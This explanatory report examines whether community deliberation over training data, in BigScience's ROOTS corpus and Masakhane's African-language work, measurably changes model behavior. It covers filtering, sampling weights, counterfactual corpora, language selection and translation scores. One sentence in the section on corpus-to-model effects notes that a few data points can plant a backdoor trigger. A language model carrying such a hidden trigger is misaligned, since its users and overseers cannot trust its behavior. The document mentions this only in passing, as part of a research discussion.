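# Does collective deliberation over training data choices change model behavior?

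## How training data choices reach a model's behavior

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a body of text called its corpus. Corpora are too large for anyone to read, so people choose sources, write rules for discarding text and set the proportions of what remains. At most companies, the staff who build the model make these choices, but a few projects have opened them to a wider group that discusses them first. BigScience, an international research workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022, assembled the multilingual corpus ROOTS this way. Masakhane, a community of researchers on African languages, creates and selects data for languages that large developers have mostly neglected.

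A model trained on data chosen through collective deliberation may behave differently from one trained on data chosen by a company, but several steps between the deliberation and the model's answers have to work first.

### From web pages to a model

The largest part of most training corpora is a web crawl, which is text that a program collects from websites. It usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers clean this text and then increase the share of sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books.

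Suppose a corpus has 100 documents of equal length, 90 in English and 10 in Yoruba, a West African language. The developer runs a filter, a program that discards documents failing some rule, and it removes 20. Fourteen are English pages of advertising, and six are good Yoruba pages that the filter misclassified as garbled English. The remaining corpus has 76 English documents and 4 in Yoruba, so Yoruba's share has fallen from 10% to 5% without anyone deciding to reduce it.

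The developer can partly repair this with sampling weights, which set how often training draws on each source. If a run reads *T* documents in all, counting repeats, it reads each document from a source with *n* documents and weight *w* an average of *wT/n* times. Suppose *T* is 160. Without special weighting, the run reads every document twice, and Yoruba makes up 8 of the 160 readings. If the developer restores Yoruba's old share by setting its weight at 10%, it makes up 16, which means four passes over each surviving page (0.10 × 160 / 4) and a little under two over each English one. The six lost pages are still missing, along with any words and subjects that only they contained.

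Real pipelines take the same steps at a scale that makes such losses hard to see. The *CuraWeb* (2026) pipeline, which draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, keeps only pages that a classifier scores as English with a confidence above 0.5, so it would exclude Yoruba entirely. Removing exact copies reduces its 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites removes another 2.3 billion. Real filters can also be lopsided, like the one in the example. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their data, cites audits that found filters disproportionately excluding text associated with minority identities.

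Weighting the data can matter just as much. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI turned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into a mix of about 6 trillion. One example setting drops the 40% of web text that a quality classifier rates lowest and repeats the top 5% seven times. To set the proportions of topics and sources, the researchers trained many small models on different mixes, scored each model on a set of tests, and used the results to predict which mix would score best. When they used tests of mathematics or coding instead, they got different mixes. Someone who wanted to influence that corpus might therefore have more effect by arguing about the tests than about documents.

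Training on the corpus is called pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token actually in the text more likely. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge of languages and subjects. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of material, such as example answers to imitate or judgments about which of two answers is better, and does much to shape how the model replies. Some developers add a stage between the two. Olmo 3 has one of 100 billion tokens, weighted heavily toward mathematics, code and question answering.

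### Three links

A discussion about training data changes a model only if it changes a decision about the data, that decision changes the corpus, and the new corpus changes the model's behavior. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others hold.

A developer may make the change a discussion called for without the discussion having caused it. For example, Yoruba speakers might meet for a month, find the fault in the filter and ask the developer to restore the six pages. If an engineer had already spotted the fault and scheduled the repair, the pages would have returned and the model would have improved without the meeting. A more discouraging case is a discussion that comes too late to affect the decision. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports, from earlier research that included interviews with practitioners, that most participatory efforts arrive after developers have settled the core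 architecture. The paper itself argues for involving people throughout the process. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, similarly advises governments in its guidelines on citizen participation to involve citizens only if the decision is still open.

The link from decision to corpus fails when a decision is made but never changes the training data. For example, the speakers might persuade a reluctant developer to restore the pages, but the website owners might refuse permission or a later filter might remove the pages again. Someone who read only the meeting minutes would count this as a success.

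In general, the link from corpus to model is well established. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) traces one mechanism. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its corpus, so the model's own predictions move toward the corpus's patterns, and tests can detect this shift. Ettinger and colleagues measured how reweighting the topics of web text affected models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Prediction on their tests improved by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts the text of the right answer. Results got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, by at most 0.035 bits per byte.

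None of this guarantees that a given change in the corpus will matter. Six pages are a large share of a 100-page corpus, but among CuraWeb's 39.1 billion pages they would ordinarily make no measurable difference. Size is only a rough guide, though, because a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behavior, according to work cited in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The direction of a change can also depend on the test. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small models that differed only in their corpus, and the ranking of the corpora reversed between a test of judging whether sentences are acceptable and a test of keeping track of a changing situation.

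Post-training can mask the effects of the pretraining corpus, but it doesn't seem to erase them. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), two research teams found in 2025 that behaviors a model acquires in pretraining are harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. Models can also differ for reasons unrelated to data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that even an exact repeat of a training recipe normally produces slightly different model weights, because computers round their sums and different hardware adds in a different order. The difference between a community's model and its rival therefore has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe before it can be attributed to data.

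A discussion's effect on the model shrinks at each step where documents are lost. If a discussion changes the decision on ten documents, but permission comes through for only five, the model can reflect only those five changes.

### Deliberation and other kinds of participation

"The community was involved" can describe very different arrangements. Suppose the developer of the 100-document corpus approaches fifty Yoruba speakers. It could pay them to write pages, with no say in what happens next. It could consult them, asking for their views and then deciding for itself. It could hold a vote on which pages to add, which would count their existing preferences but give them no chance to explain their choices. Or it could have them deliberate. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) defines deliberation as a respectful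 and thoughtful exchange of arguments that aims at a collective judgment. In such an exchange, one speaker might point out that all four surviving pages are Bible translations, and others who had wanted more religious text might change their minds.

The OECD makes the same distinction between public consultation, which yields a sum of individual preferences, and deliberation, which yields a shared judgment. Participatory budgeting, in which residents allocate public money, can yield either, depending on whether they only vote or also discuss the options.

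Whether a group deliberates is separate from how much power it has, since a careful deliberation may be only advisory and a vote without discussion may be binding. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, use a scale that runs from consultation through inclusion, where outsiders deliberate over particular design choices, to collaboration and finally ownership, where they shape the whole process. They place the workers who rate pairs of model answers at the consultation end. Public exercises in writing rules for a model reach inclusion in some respects, but they argue that even there nothing guarantees that people's contributions will reach the model. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank levels of public involvement by power alone. At the lowest level, a process informs the developer, which remains free to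 decide. Above that, the process produces a decision that stands unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At a higher level still, the decision is binding.

ROOTS is close to the deliberative end, since BigScience tried to reach decisions by consensus among the participants they affected, although it adopted its ethical charter by questionnaire. Masakhane is closer to ownership, because people who speak and study African languages make much of the data themselves. An ordinary company corpus, such as the 20.7 trillion tokens used to train *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), is at the other end. The developer sets the rules, including a classifier for "policy-prohibited data", and nobody asks the people who wrote the web pages before using their text.

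### The counterfactual corpus

Finding out whether deliberation had an effect requires comparing the corpus a community chose with the counterfactual corpus, which the same project would have built with the same resources but without deliberation. If the resulting model is good at Yoruba, that alone does not show that the deliberation had any effect. For example, if the participants chose the Yoruba Wikipedia, a developer working alone would very likely have chosen it too, so that part of the corpus is no evidence either way.

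Nobody can directly observe the corpus that would have been chosen without deliberation, so people tend to use some company's model for comparison. This is a poor substitute because the two models usually differ in size, date and training method as well as in who chose the data. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* makes the general point that in web-scale work, the effect of the corpus is hard to separate from the effects of filtering, mixing and scale.

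Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write in *BigScience* that they could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer people by filtering an existing source such as OSCAR, a corpus of crawled web text. They rejected this alternative because it would not have met the project's goals of responsibility and inclusivity. That reason concerns how the project should be run, and doesn't show how different BLOOM, the model they trained on ROOTS, would have been with this alternative.

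The definition says "same resources" because discussion takes time. A project without it could have spent those hours cleaning text or asking for permissions, so its corpus might be better in places. If the fifty Yoruba speakers had sent in links to good pages and never talked to one another, the corpus might have come out much the same, and the gain would have come from participation. To credit deliberation in particular, we have to compare the corpus with what the same people would have contributed without exchanging reasons.

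### Coverage, values and legitimacy

Changing the training corpus can change a model's coverage and its values. Coverage means which languages, places and subjects the model handles, and how well. Values means regular tendencies in the model's judgments, opinions and treatment of social groups, as measured by a stated test. Adding more Yoruba pages would probably improve the model's Yoruba, but that improvement would not be evidence that its answers about family or religion had also shifted.

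*Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives an example of the difference between a model's language coverage and its values. Fieldwork in Senegal found that for Wolof speakers the word *demokaraasi* has more to do with collective security and solidarity than with choosing among candidates. A model could write fluent Wolof and still use the word in the sense most common in English text. A developer who expanded a Wolof corpus with translated English articles might well produce such a model, improving its coverage but hardly changing its values.

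Unlike both, legitimacy concerns the process rather than the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry distinguishes two ways to justify a method of collective decision: instrumentally, by how its results compare with those of other methods, and intrinsically, by values inherent in the method, such as treating people as equals. The OECD claims that citizen participation has both instrumental and intrinsic benefits. For training data, the intrinsic argument is that people should have a say in how others use their language and writing, even if the model comes out the same. In the case where the engineer had already scheduled the repair, the meeting didn't change the model, but the speakers could still reasonably prefer to have been part of the decision.

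Some philosophers reject this. Pure instrumentalists hold that only the quality of the outcomes can justify giving anyone power over others, so for them a process that leaves the model unchanged wasn't worth the effort unless it brought some other benefit, such as trust or skills. A finding of no effect on behavior would therefore count heavily against deliberation for instrumentalists, but hardly at all for some other readers. A large effect doesn't make a process fair either, since a handful of enthusiasts who represent only themselves could persuade a developer to transform its corpus, and the model might change a great deal.

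## What BigScience's participants decided about the ROOTS corpus

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and the two public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay about how the machine could be used for AI research. According to Akiki and colleagues, Wolf and the two bodies quickly settled on training a language model with around 100 billion parameters, because private companies were training most models of that size without outside oversight. The decision to build a large model therefore came before any wider discussion. Participants also had no control over the deadline for the corpus, which was set by the supercomputer's schedule.

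The workshop ran from May 2021 to July 2022 and drew over 1,000 volunteers, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023), a study of three open AI projects. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 1,200 registrations, but Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released work to only 365 people. These contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the US. Most of the 24 people who answered an exit survey had a background in computer science, often combined with another field such as linguistics or law. So the people who deliberated over ROOTS were mainly researchers, and although many spoke the languages in question, nobody had chosen them to represent other speakers.

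BigScience began with ten working groups and grew to 30. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) names four that organized the corpus. Data Governance defined the project's values and its approach to using and releasing data. Data Sourcing and Preparation oversaw the collection and cleaning of text. Privacy handled personal information, and Legal Scholarship studied the laws of the many countries involved.

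All the groups worked under an ethical charter that participants had drafted together. In it, BigScience promised to release its results openly, "taking into account the risks", and made contributors responsible for their work individually and collectively. Values this general can support opposite decisions about a corpus. For example, participants could cite openness to justify publishing every file, or responsibility to justify withholding files that contain people's phone numbers.

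The project's groups worked by consensus, moving ahead once they had addressed the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. They communicated mostly in writing so that people on different continents could take part. Ideally the groups would have settled governance first, then found sources, then cleaned the text, but the deadline forced them to do much of this in parallel. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, the founding institutions, chiefly Hugging Face, often used their own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without this help. They don't list the decisions that Hugging Face helped to settle, so its influence on the corpus is hard to judge.

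### Which languages to include

Le Scao and colleagues describe how BigScience chose its languages in stages. It started with eight of the world's largest languages by number of speakers and invited fluent speakers of each to join. On the recommendation of language communities, it then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, a family that covers much of sub-Saharan Africa. It also widened Hindi and Urdu to a group it called Indic, which included Dravidian languages of southern India such as Tamil. Finally, any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its processing. BigScience set this condition to avoid a common problem with web corpora, in which software identifies the language of each page and nobody on the team can tell when it is wrong.

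Le Scao and colleagues list the size of each language's text in bytes (a byte stores one unaccented Latin letter), which shows how much the widening added. The 20 Niger-Congo languages other than Swahili total 197.6 million bytes, or 0.012% of the 1.61 trillion bytes in ROOTS. Yoruba and Kinyarwanda make up two thirds of those 197.6 million bytes. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170,360 bytes, about as much text as a 100-page book.

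The 11 Indic languages other than Hindi and Urdu total 43.9 GB, or 2.7% of ROOTS. That is more than 200 times what the African languages added. Bengali accounts for 18.6 GB of it and Tamil for 8 GB. These sizes somewhat overstate the amount of text, because a character in these scripts takes three bytes in UTF-8.

A share of 0.012% can still matter to the speakers of these languages. For a model that would otherwise be trained on almost no Yoruba, 90 MB could make the difference between some ability in the language and almost none. The same data is much less likely to have changed how BLOOM behaves in English or French.

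These figures are right only if BigScience would have kept to its original list without the communities' advice. If it had filtered a web crawl in every language with enough text, ROOTS would have included Bengali anyway, since the OSCAR crawl contains it. In that case the advice on Indic languages added much less than 44 GB.

The requirement for committed speakers also kept languages out, which may have changed the corpus more than the languages it let in. Basque and Catalan, which presumably entered under the three-speaker rule, together make up 20.2 GB, or 1.25% of ROOTS. The corpus has no Russian, German or Japanese, although all three have a great deal of text online and a developer starting from a crawl would very likely have included them. Some participants did know German, which came second to English among the languages in the exit survey, but there seems to have been no group of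 German speakers willing to take on the work.

### From catalogue entries to text

*Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes how BigScience looked for sources. The project built an online catalogue and held video hackathons of one to six hours in October, November and December 2021. Masakhane helped organize the session on African languages, Machine Learning Tokyo the one on Asian languages, and LatinX in AI the one on Latin American Spanish. Participants filled in a form about each source, giving its languages, place of origin, owner and license, and the personal information it was likely to contain.

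Forty-one people submitted entries, fewer than the organizers had hoped for, and a follow-up survey with 11 responses suggested that most already belonged to BigScience or a partner organization. Participants could discuss particular sources with a BigScience member, but their task was to supply entries. They didn't have to agree on what the whole corpus should contain, so there was participation but little deliberation.

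By December 14, the catalogue had 192 entries. English and Spanish together made up about half of the target languages recorded, which McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute partly to where the contributors came from and which languages they knew. Nobody had recorded licensing information for 71 of the entries. The catalogue later grew to 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language group.

The number of catalogue entries was a poor guide to the amount of text in the finished corpus. In December, the catalogue had 29 entries for Niger-Congo languages, 15% of the total, and 29 for Vietnamese. The finished corpus has 43.7 GB of Vietnamese text and 0.43 GB for all the Niger-Congo languages together, including Swahili. One reason is that 13 of the Niger-Congo entries were for organizations that might hold or know of text, compared with 6 of the Vietnamese entries. Another is that Vietnamese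 received additional text from OSCAR.

The gap between what participants chose and what entered the corpus is clearest for websites. Participants proposed 456 sites to improve the geographical spread of the sources, and the catalogue supplied another 192. After removing duplicates, the project had 614 domain names. It looked for copies of the sites in 18 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 and 2021 instead of crawling them itself. Common Crawl had no pages for 48 of the sites, and another 27 yielded no ordinary web pages, which left 539. The team then cleaned the text, dropped some duplicates of other sources, and discarded every site with less than 2 MB remaining. This process produced 147 datasets, so about three quarters of the proposed sites contributed nothing through it.

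The size rule removed less than 0.8 GB of data, or 0.05% of ROOTS, even if it accounted for all 392 sites dropped at the last stage. But that is up to four times as much data as the 20 additional Niger-Congo languages have combined, so the rule could have mattered a good deal for a small language.

According to Laurençon and colleagues, 62% of ROOTS came from sources that the community selected. That figure includes programming code, which makes up nearly 11% of the corpus, so selected text in human languages makes up about 51%. Part of this text came from large datasets that a developer working alone could easily have found, such as the scientific papers in S2ORC. A significant part of the Chinese text came from WuDao, which is itself a corpus of web pages. The papers don't give the share of ROOTS that would have been missing without the participants' knowledge, but it must be well below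 51%.

There is some evidence that the selected sources differ from an ordinary web crawl. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces fewer tokens when the text resembles the corpus it was trained on. Laurençon and colleagues ran three tokenizers over the English parts of ROOTS. The one trained on C4, a widely used web corpus, split several academic and technical collections into unusually many tokens. Both this tokenizer and one trained on the Pile, a corpus of mostly English datasets, did the same with Global Voices, which carries news about regions outside the English-speaking world. The comparison is rough because the tokenizers also differ in design, but it suggests that choosing sources by hand brought in kinds of text that were scarce in the standard corpora.

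### The web crawl and its filters

Laurençon and colleagues write that the selected sources left them "missing about one third of data" needed to make the best use of their computing budget, so they took the remaining 38% of the corpus from OSCAR. They also feared that leaving out web-crawled text would invalidate comparisons between BLOOM and earlier models, which had relied heavily on it. The size of the compute grant and the field's reliance on web crawls thus determined the origin of about 610 GB of text, some 3,100 times as much as the widening of Swahili added.

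The participants had more influence on how to filter this text. They decided that filters should remove only pages that nobody had written for human readers, such as spam and leftover code, and that the people selecting sources should make the choices about content. The filters scored each page on measures such as how often it repeated text, how many special characters it had and how improbable its wording was according to a language model. They also measured the share of function words like "the" and "of", and discarded pages below a set threshold. Pages that spammers write to attract search engines often list names and products, so they contain few of these words.

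BigScience asked native speakers to set the filtering thresholds for each language, since a cutoff that works for English may be wrong for Vietnamese. They used a tool that showed which documents a given setting would remove. They also adapted the lists of words used to detect pornographic spam, and BigScience told them to leave out general terms about sexuality and avoid false positives. This was a response to a problem found in an earlier audit of a corpus, cited by Le Scao and colleagues, where a blocklist meant for pornography had also removed text by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English.

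Speakers set the filter thresholds for 13 languages. The resulting filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents, 17.2% of the English ones and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. The Bengali part of the crawl may have contained more junk, so this range doesn't show how much difference the speakers made. Measuring that would require running a single set of thresholds over all 13 languages and comparing what remained, and BigScience didn't report such a comparison.

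A clearer effect of the rule is that ROOTS took no OSCAR text in other languages, including Tamil, Swahili and Yoruba, because no native speakers were available to set thresholds for them. A developer less concerned with quality might have included more text in these languages, much of it bad. Whether that would have made a model better or worse in Yoruba is an open question, but the rule may have excluded some useful Yoruba pages.

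Some technical steps that didn't depend on the speakers also had a large effect. For example, a search for long passages repeated across documents found that, on average, about 22% of the bytes in the OSCAR data were duplicate text. The speakers' thresholds had an effect of similar size, although it was measured in documents rather than bytes.

Participants also changed decisions after inspecting the data. An early filter for the selected websites was meant to remove menus and advertisements by deleting lines that appeared on many pages. When the team looked at examples, it found that the filter was deleting whole passages of news articles, because the sites had moved their articles to new addresses and the archive held several copies. The team fixed this by removing duplicate addresses first. This change required no persuasion, and a company engineer with the same tool could have spotted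 the fault.

### Code

BigScience's participants deliberated little over the code in ROOTS, which totals 175 GB in 13 programming languages. They included code to test how a language model handles it alongside human languages, and they copied the list of programming languages from DeepMind's code-writing model, AlphaCode. Java, PHP and C++ account for more than half of the files.

A bug in the software that prepared the code also excluded files under every open license except the GPL, a family of licenses that let anyone reuse a program as long as they share their own version on the same terms. Laurençon and colleagues disclose the bug but don't say how much code it removed. GPL projects may differ from others in subject and style, so the bug could well have changed what BLOOM learned about programming. It affected a part of ROOTS almost 900 times the size of the text in the 20 additional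 Niger-Congo languages.

### Permissions, release and the proposed stewardship organization

Unlike most developers, BigScience sought explicit permission from some providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages S2ORC. Le Scao and colleagues say that it did so whenever possible, but they don't report how many providers it asked or how many refused. According to Akiki and colleagues, BigScience had no money to pay publishers licensing fees.

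The Data Governance group had a more ambitious plan, detailed in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). The group proposed a Data Stewardship Organization, a forum in which the people with rights over text, those who store it and those who train models on it would settle the terms of its use. For example, a Yoruba newspaper that wanted to contribute its archive for research only would sign an agreement with a data host, preferably an institution in the same region that shared its legal system and understood its concerns. A developer who wanted the archive would then sign a second agreement with the host, accepting the newspaper's conditions and agreeing not to distribute copies.

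The host would have to honor legitimate requests from people named in an article to remove it. Developers might also have to download a fresh version after a fixed period, so that deleted articles did not remain in old copies. The stewardship organization would supply standard agreements for providers without lawyers, keep different licenses compatible, and bring in legal experts and advocacy groups, but it would not be a party to these contracts.

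BigScience did not manage to set up the full organization before training began, so the plan had only a limited influence on BLOOM. Even with the full organization in place, the newspaper could have withdrawn its archive only from future models, and existing models would have kept what they had learned from it. The draft agreement between provider and host requires a host to stop using the data within 14 days of the contract's end and then delete it, but this doesn't affect "derived work" already completed. The draft defines derived work as any artifact created from the data, which would seem to include a trained model.

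The plan did influence the release of the corpus. BigScience kept its sources separate until the last stages of processing so that it could treat each according to its own terms. After considering licenses, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians, it judged that it could distribute 223 of the 498 component datasets. Users have to commit to the ethical charter to get access, and researchers who need the whole corpus can apply to join the project's own analysis of it. These decisions affect who can study ROOTS, but they didn't change what BLOOM learned from it, because the model trained on all 498 datasets.

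### The decisions side by side

The table lists each decision with the likely default, an estimate of what a team following common practice at the time would have done. Percentages are shares of the whole corpus.

| Decision | Who or what decided | Likely default | Change in bytes | Did BigScience measure the effect on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen Swahili to Niger-Congo languages | Participants, on the advice of language communities | Swahili only | +198 MB (0.012%) | No |
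| Widen Hindi and Urdu to Indic languages | Participants, on the advice of language communities | Hindi and Urdu only, or any language with enough web text | Up to +44 GB (2.7%) | No |
| Require three committed speakers for any further language | Participants | Languages with the most web text | About +20 GB for Basque and Catalan (1.25%); unknown loss of Russian, German, Japanese and others | No |
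| Select sources through a catalogue and lists of websites | Hackathon participants and working groups | A web crawl and well-known datasets | Well below 820 GB (51%) | No |
| Set filter thresholds by language | Native speakers of 13 languages | The same thresholds for all | Unknown | No |
| Fill the shortfall from OSCAR | Compute budget and research convention | The same, probably with a larger share | About 610 GB (38%) came from OSCAR | No |
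| Choose the programming languages | Data team, copying AlphaCode | The same or a similar list | Probably little; code totals 175 GB (11%) | No |
| Keep only GPL code | A bug | Code under several open licenses | Unknown loss | No |
| Redact some personal information from OSCAR | Several working groups, by consensus | Less redaction or none | Unknown, probably small | No |
| Ask some providers for permission | Data Governance group | Use the text without asking | Unknown | No |
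| Restrict access to the corpus | Data Governance group | Publish everything or nothing | None | No effect possible |

The largest figures in the table are for choices that a developer working alone would probably have made too. Among the choices that BigScience's discussions seem to have changed, adding Indic languages had the largest known effect, though even that depends on what default we assume. Excluding Russian, German and other large languages may have mattered more, but nobody seems to have set out to exclude them.

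The last column reflects a difference in how BigScience treated data and engineering. Le Scao and colleagues describe training smaller models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to compare designs for BLOOM before choosing one. The project also used small models to compare three existing corpora (C4, the Pile and OSCAR). But it reported no experiment comparing a model trained on ROOTS with one trained on a version of ROOTS that left out a particular decision. It tested the finished model on translation and other tasks, but those scores reflect all the decisions at once, along with BLOOM's size and design.

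### Disagreements and how they ended

The published accounts describe few disputes. The clearest was over which personal information to redact from the web crawl. Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, recall a lively conversation between members of several working groups. Removing more numbers would protect more people, but the available tools could not reliably tell a phone number from a harmless number, and a model trained on few numbers and dates would be worse at using them. They write that this "tested the consensus-based decision process" before the groups settled on rules. The final rules replaced email addresses, social media handles, internet addresses and long identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers, but left years and simple numbers alone.

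These rules look like a compromise between the two concerns, and deliberation may have changed the corpus. However, the account doesn't record participants' starting positions or whether anyone changed their mind, and an engineer worried about the same two risks might have quickly written similar rules alone.

There is better evidence of an argument changing a decision in the work on data values, where the published record includes an objection, the people who raised it and a principle that reflects it. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia pointed out that fully open data can be exploitative, because outsiders can profit from a community's language and give nothing back. In their paper on data governance, Jernite and colleagues connect this objection to a value they called "just rewards", the right to share in the benefits of one's language data. The objection also fits the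 decision not to equate inclusive research with open data, and so the restricted release. But the principle mainly affected the terms of access, which did not alter BLOOM's training.

Three co-leads wrote most of the first planning documents, and about ten people then refined these values in regular meetings. They debated definitions before choosing labels, and in the process "inclusion" became "representativeness", meaning that the data should capture the full diversity of human language use. The group later grew to more than 50 people, but newcomers received the existing values when they joined. Jernite and colleagues warn that people who write standards first tend to protect their own interests, and one of their values, participation, allows the others to be revised later in response to participants' needs.

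The papers give few details about other disagreements. The team had two versions of OpenITI, a collection of historical Arabic texts, and reached consensus on using the processed one. Akiki and colleagues say that emotions played a role when people defined the charter's values, and that participation rose once people had a draft to react to. Laurençon and colleagues mention discussions about using OSCAR despite the charter's emphasis on people's rights, and they list the lack of consent as a main limitation of the corpus. They don't say whether anyone argued for a smaller model that could have been trained without OSCAR.

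Similarly, the papers report that language communities recommended the wider language groups, but they don't describe the exchange or any alternatives. They also don't say who chose the 2 MB cutoff for websites, or whether anyone from the smaller language communities objected. Project participants wrote all these first-hand accounts, and many worked for Hugging Face, so they had some reason to present the process as successful. But they included complaints from the exit survey about the dominance of English, poor communication between groups and a lack of steering.

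The working groups kept their documents in a shared online folder that the public could read, which may contain more evidence. Comment threads on the documents were one of the main places for discussion, so someone could compare successive drafts to see which proposals changed after which comments. Most of the discussion took place on Slack, but those conversations would be harder to recover because they happened in Hugging Face's own workspace.

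## How Masakhane's community creates and chooses data

BigScience's participants had to agree on one corpus because they were training one model. Masakhane's members helped BigScience find African sources, but they mostly build datasets and tests for particular languages, and each group can go ahead without the others' agreement. This lets a few speakers of a small language start work quickly, but there is no single Masakhane corpus to compare with ROOTS.

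Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. It had 144 participants from 17 African countries by February 2020 (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020, *Masakhane*) and now has more than 1,000, according to its website. Anyone who accepts the code of conduct can join. The community set no academic requirements because so few people in sub-Saharan Africa go to university.

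Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, describe how Masakhane's members organize themselves. Nobody has a fixed role. Someone who joins hoping to translate teaching materials into their own language might learn to train models, then advise others on what text to collect. Members hold weekly video meetings, vote on the agendas, talk on Slack in between, and publish their notes so that people can miss a meeting without dropping out.

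These votes influence which research questions the community takes up, but in 2020 individual members picked the languages to work on. A Fon speaker who wanted a model that translated into Fon, a language of Benin, did not have to persuade anyone else. Masakhane gave speakers a lot of control over work on their languages without requiring much deliberation.

On its website, Masakhane also refuses to support "parachute research" from richer countries and objects to projects that involve Africans only as suppliers or consumers of data. It tells researchers who want its help to join the community and build long-term relationships.

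### Choices and constraints in the 2020 translation study

Nekoto and colleagues present Masakhane's first year as an experiment on whether participation can help build translation systems for languages with little data. They judged it by the number and variety of participants, languages and research outputs, and by the health of the community. The experiment had no control group, so it can show that the approach is workable but not that it beats an alternative.

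The community grew to over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a trained translation model, its test score, and the settings and code needed to reproduce it. Nekoto and colleagues report that the models translate from English into 39 African languages. Their list of scores includes only 33 of these languages, because eight appear twice with different training data. The remaining benchmarks translate from French or into English.

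Contributors chose the language pairs they valued most, and many chose languages that developers had ignored. Sixteen of the target languages were in the bottom category of a scale that ranks languages by how much data exists for them.

Contributors had much less choice about the text. A translation model learns from parallel text, the same sentences in two languages, and most of these languages had very little of it. There were no Wikipedia articles in Luo, Fon or Dendi. Most contributors therefore trained their models on JW300, a collection of translated publications by Jehovah's Witnesses. Orife and colleagues explain that JW300 paired English with 101 African languages, and that the organizers built it into the starter notebook, a ready-made program that newcomers could run on a free Google processor for a few hours. This made it easy to take part but also made religious text the default.

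Some participants created or collected data themselves. A Nigerian team translated its own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses, because its members wanted models to learn from text that represented their culture. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament met an engineer through the community and helped extract parliamentary translations, which were public but hard to access because they were behind internal tools.

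An outside developer would probably not have produced the Nigerian or Namibian text, so these projects are the clearest cases of the community adding to the available data. However, Nekoto and colleagues don't report how much text the projects produced. For the models trained on JW300 alone, a developer could have run the same notebook on all 101 languages without consulting any speakers, but could not have told whether the translations were good.

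### What speakers found when they corrected the translations

The usual automatic score for translation is BLEU, which measures how closely a model's output matches a human translation of the same text. The formula is

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the human translation, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. *B* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human translation, in which case it lowers the score.

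Suppose the human translation is "wash your hands with soap today" and the model writes "wash your hands with water today". The model's version matches five of six words, three of five two-word sequences, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of about 54. That score is high even though the translation has lost the advice about soap. BLEU can also give a low score to a correct translation because its wording differs from the human one.

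Nekoto and colleagues also took most of their test sentences from JW300. They kept these sentences out of the training data, but chose ones that appeared in as many languages as possible, which they acknowledge favors common phrases. A model could therefore do well on this test by learning one publisher's stock expressions.

To see how the models handled other subjects, 11 volunteers corrected translations into nine languages over 10 days. The texts were a COVID-19 survey with 39 questions and statements, and extracts from TED talks. Nekoto and colleagues report 707 corrected translations in total, although their counts for the individual languages add up to 747. In this method, called post-editing, a speaker changes the model's output until it is correct. The BLEU metric then compares the original output with the corrected version, so a translation that needed few changes scores high.

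| Language | Training sentences | BLEU on JW300 test | BLEU on corrected COVID-19 survey | BLEU on corrected TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 9.76 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | – | 7.90 |
| Hausa (two correctors for COVID-19) | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 and 26.56 | 20.42 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
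| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | – | 60.47 |

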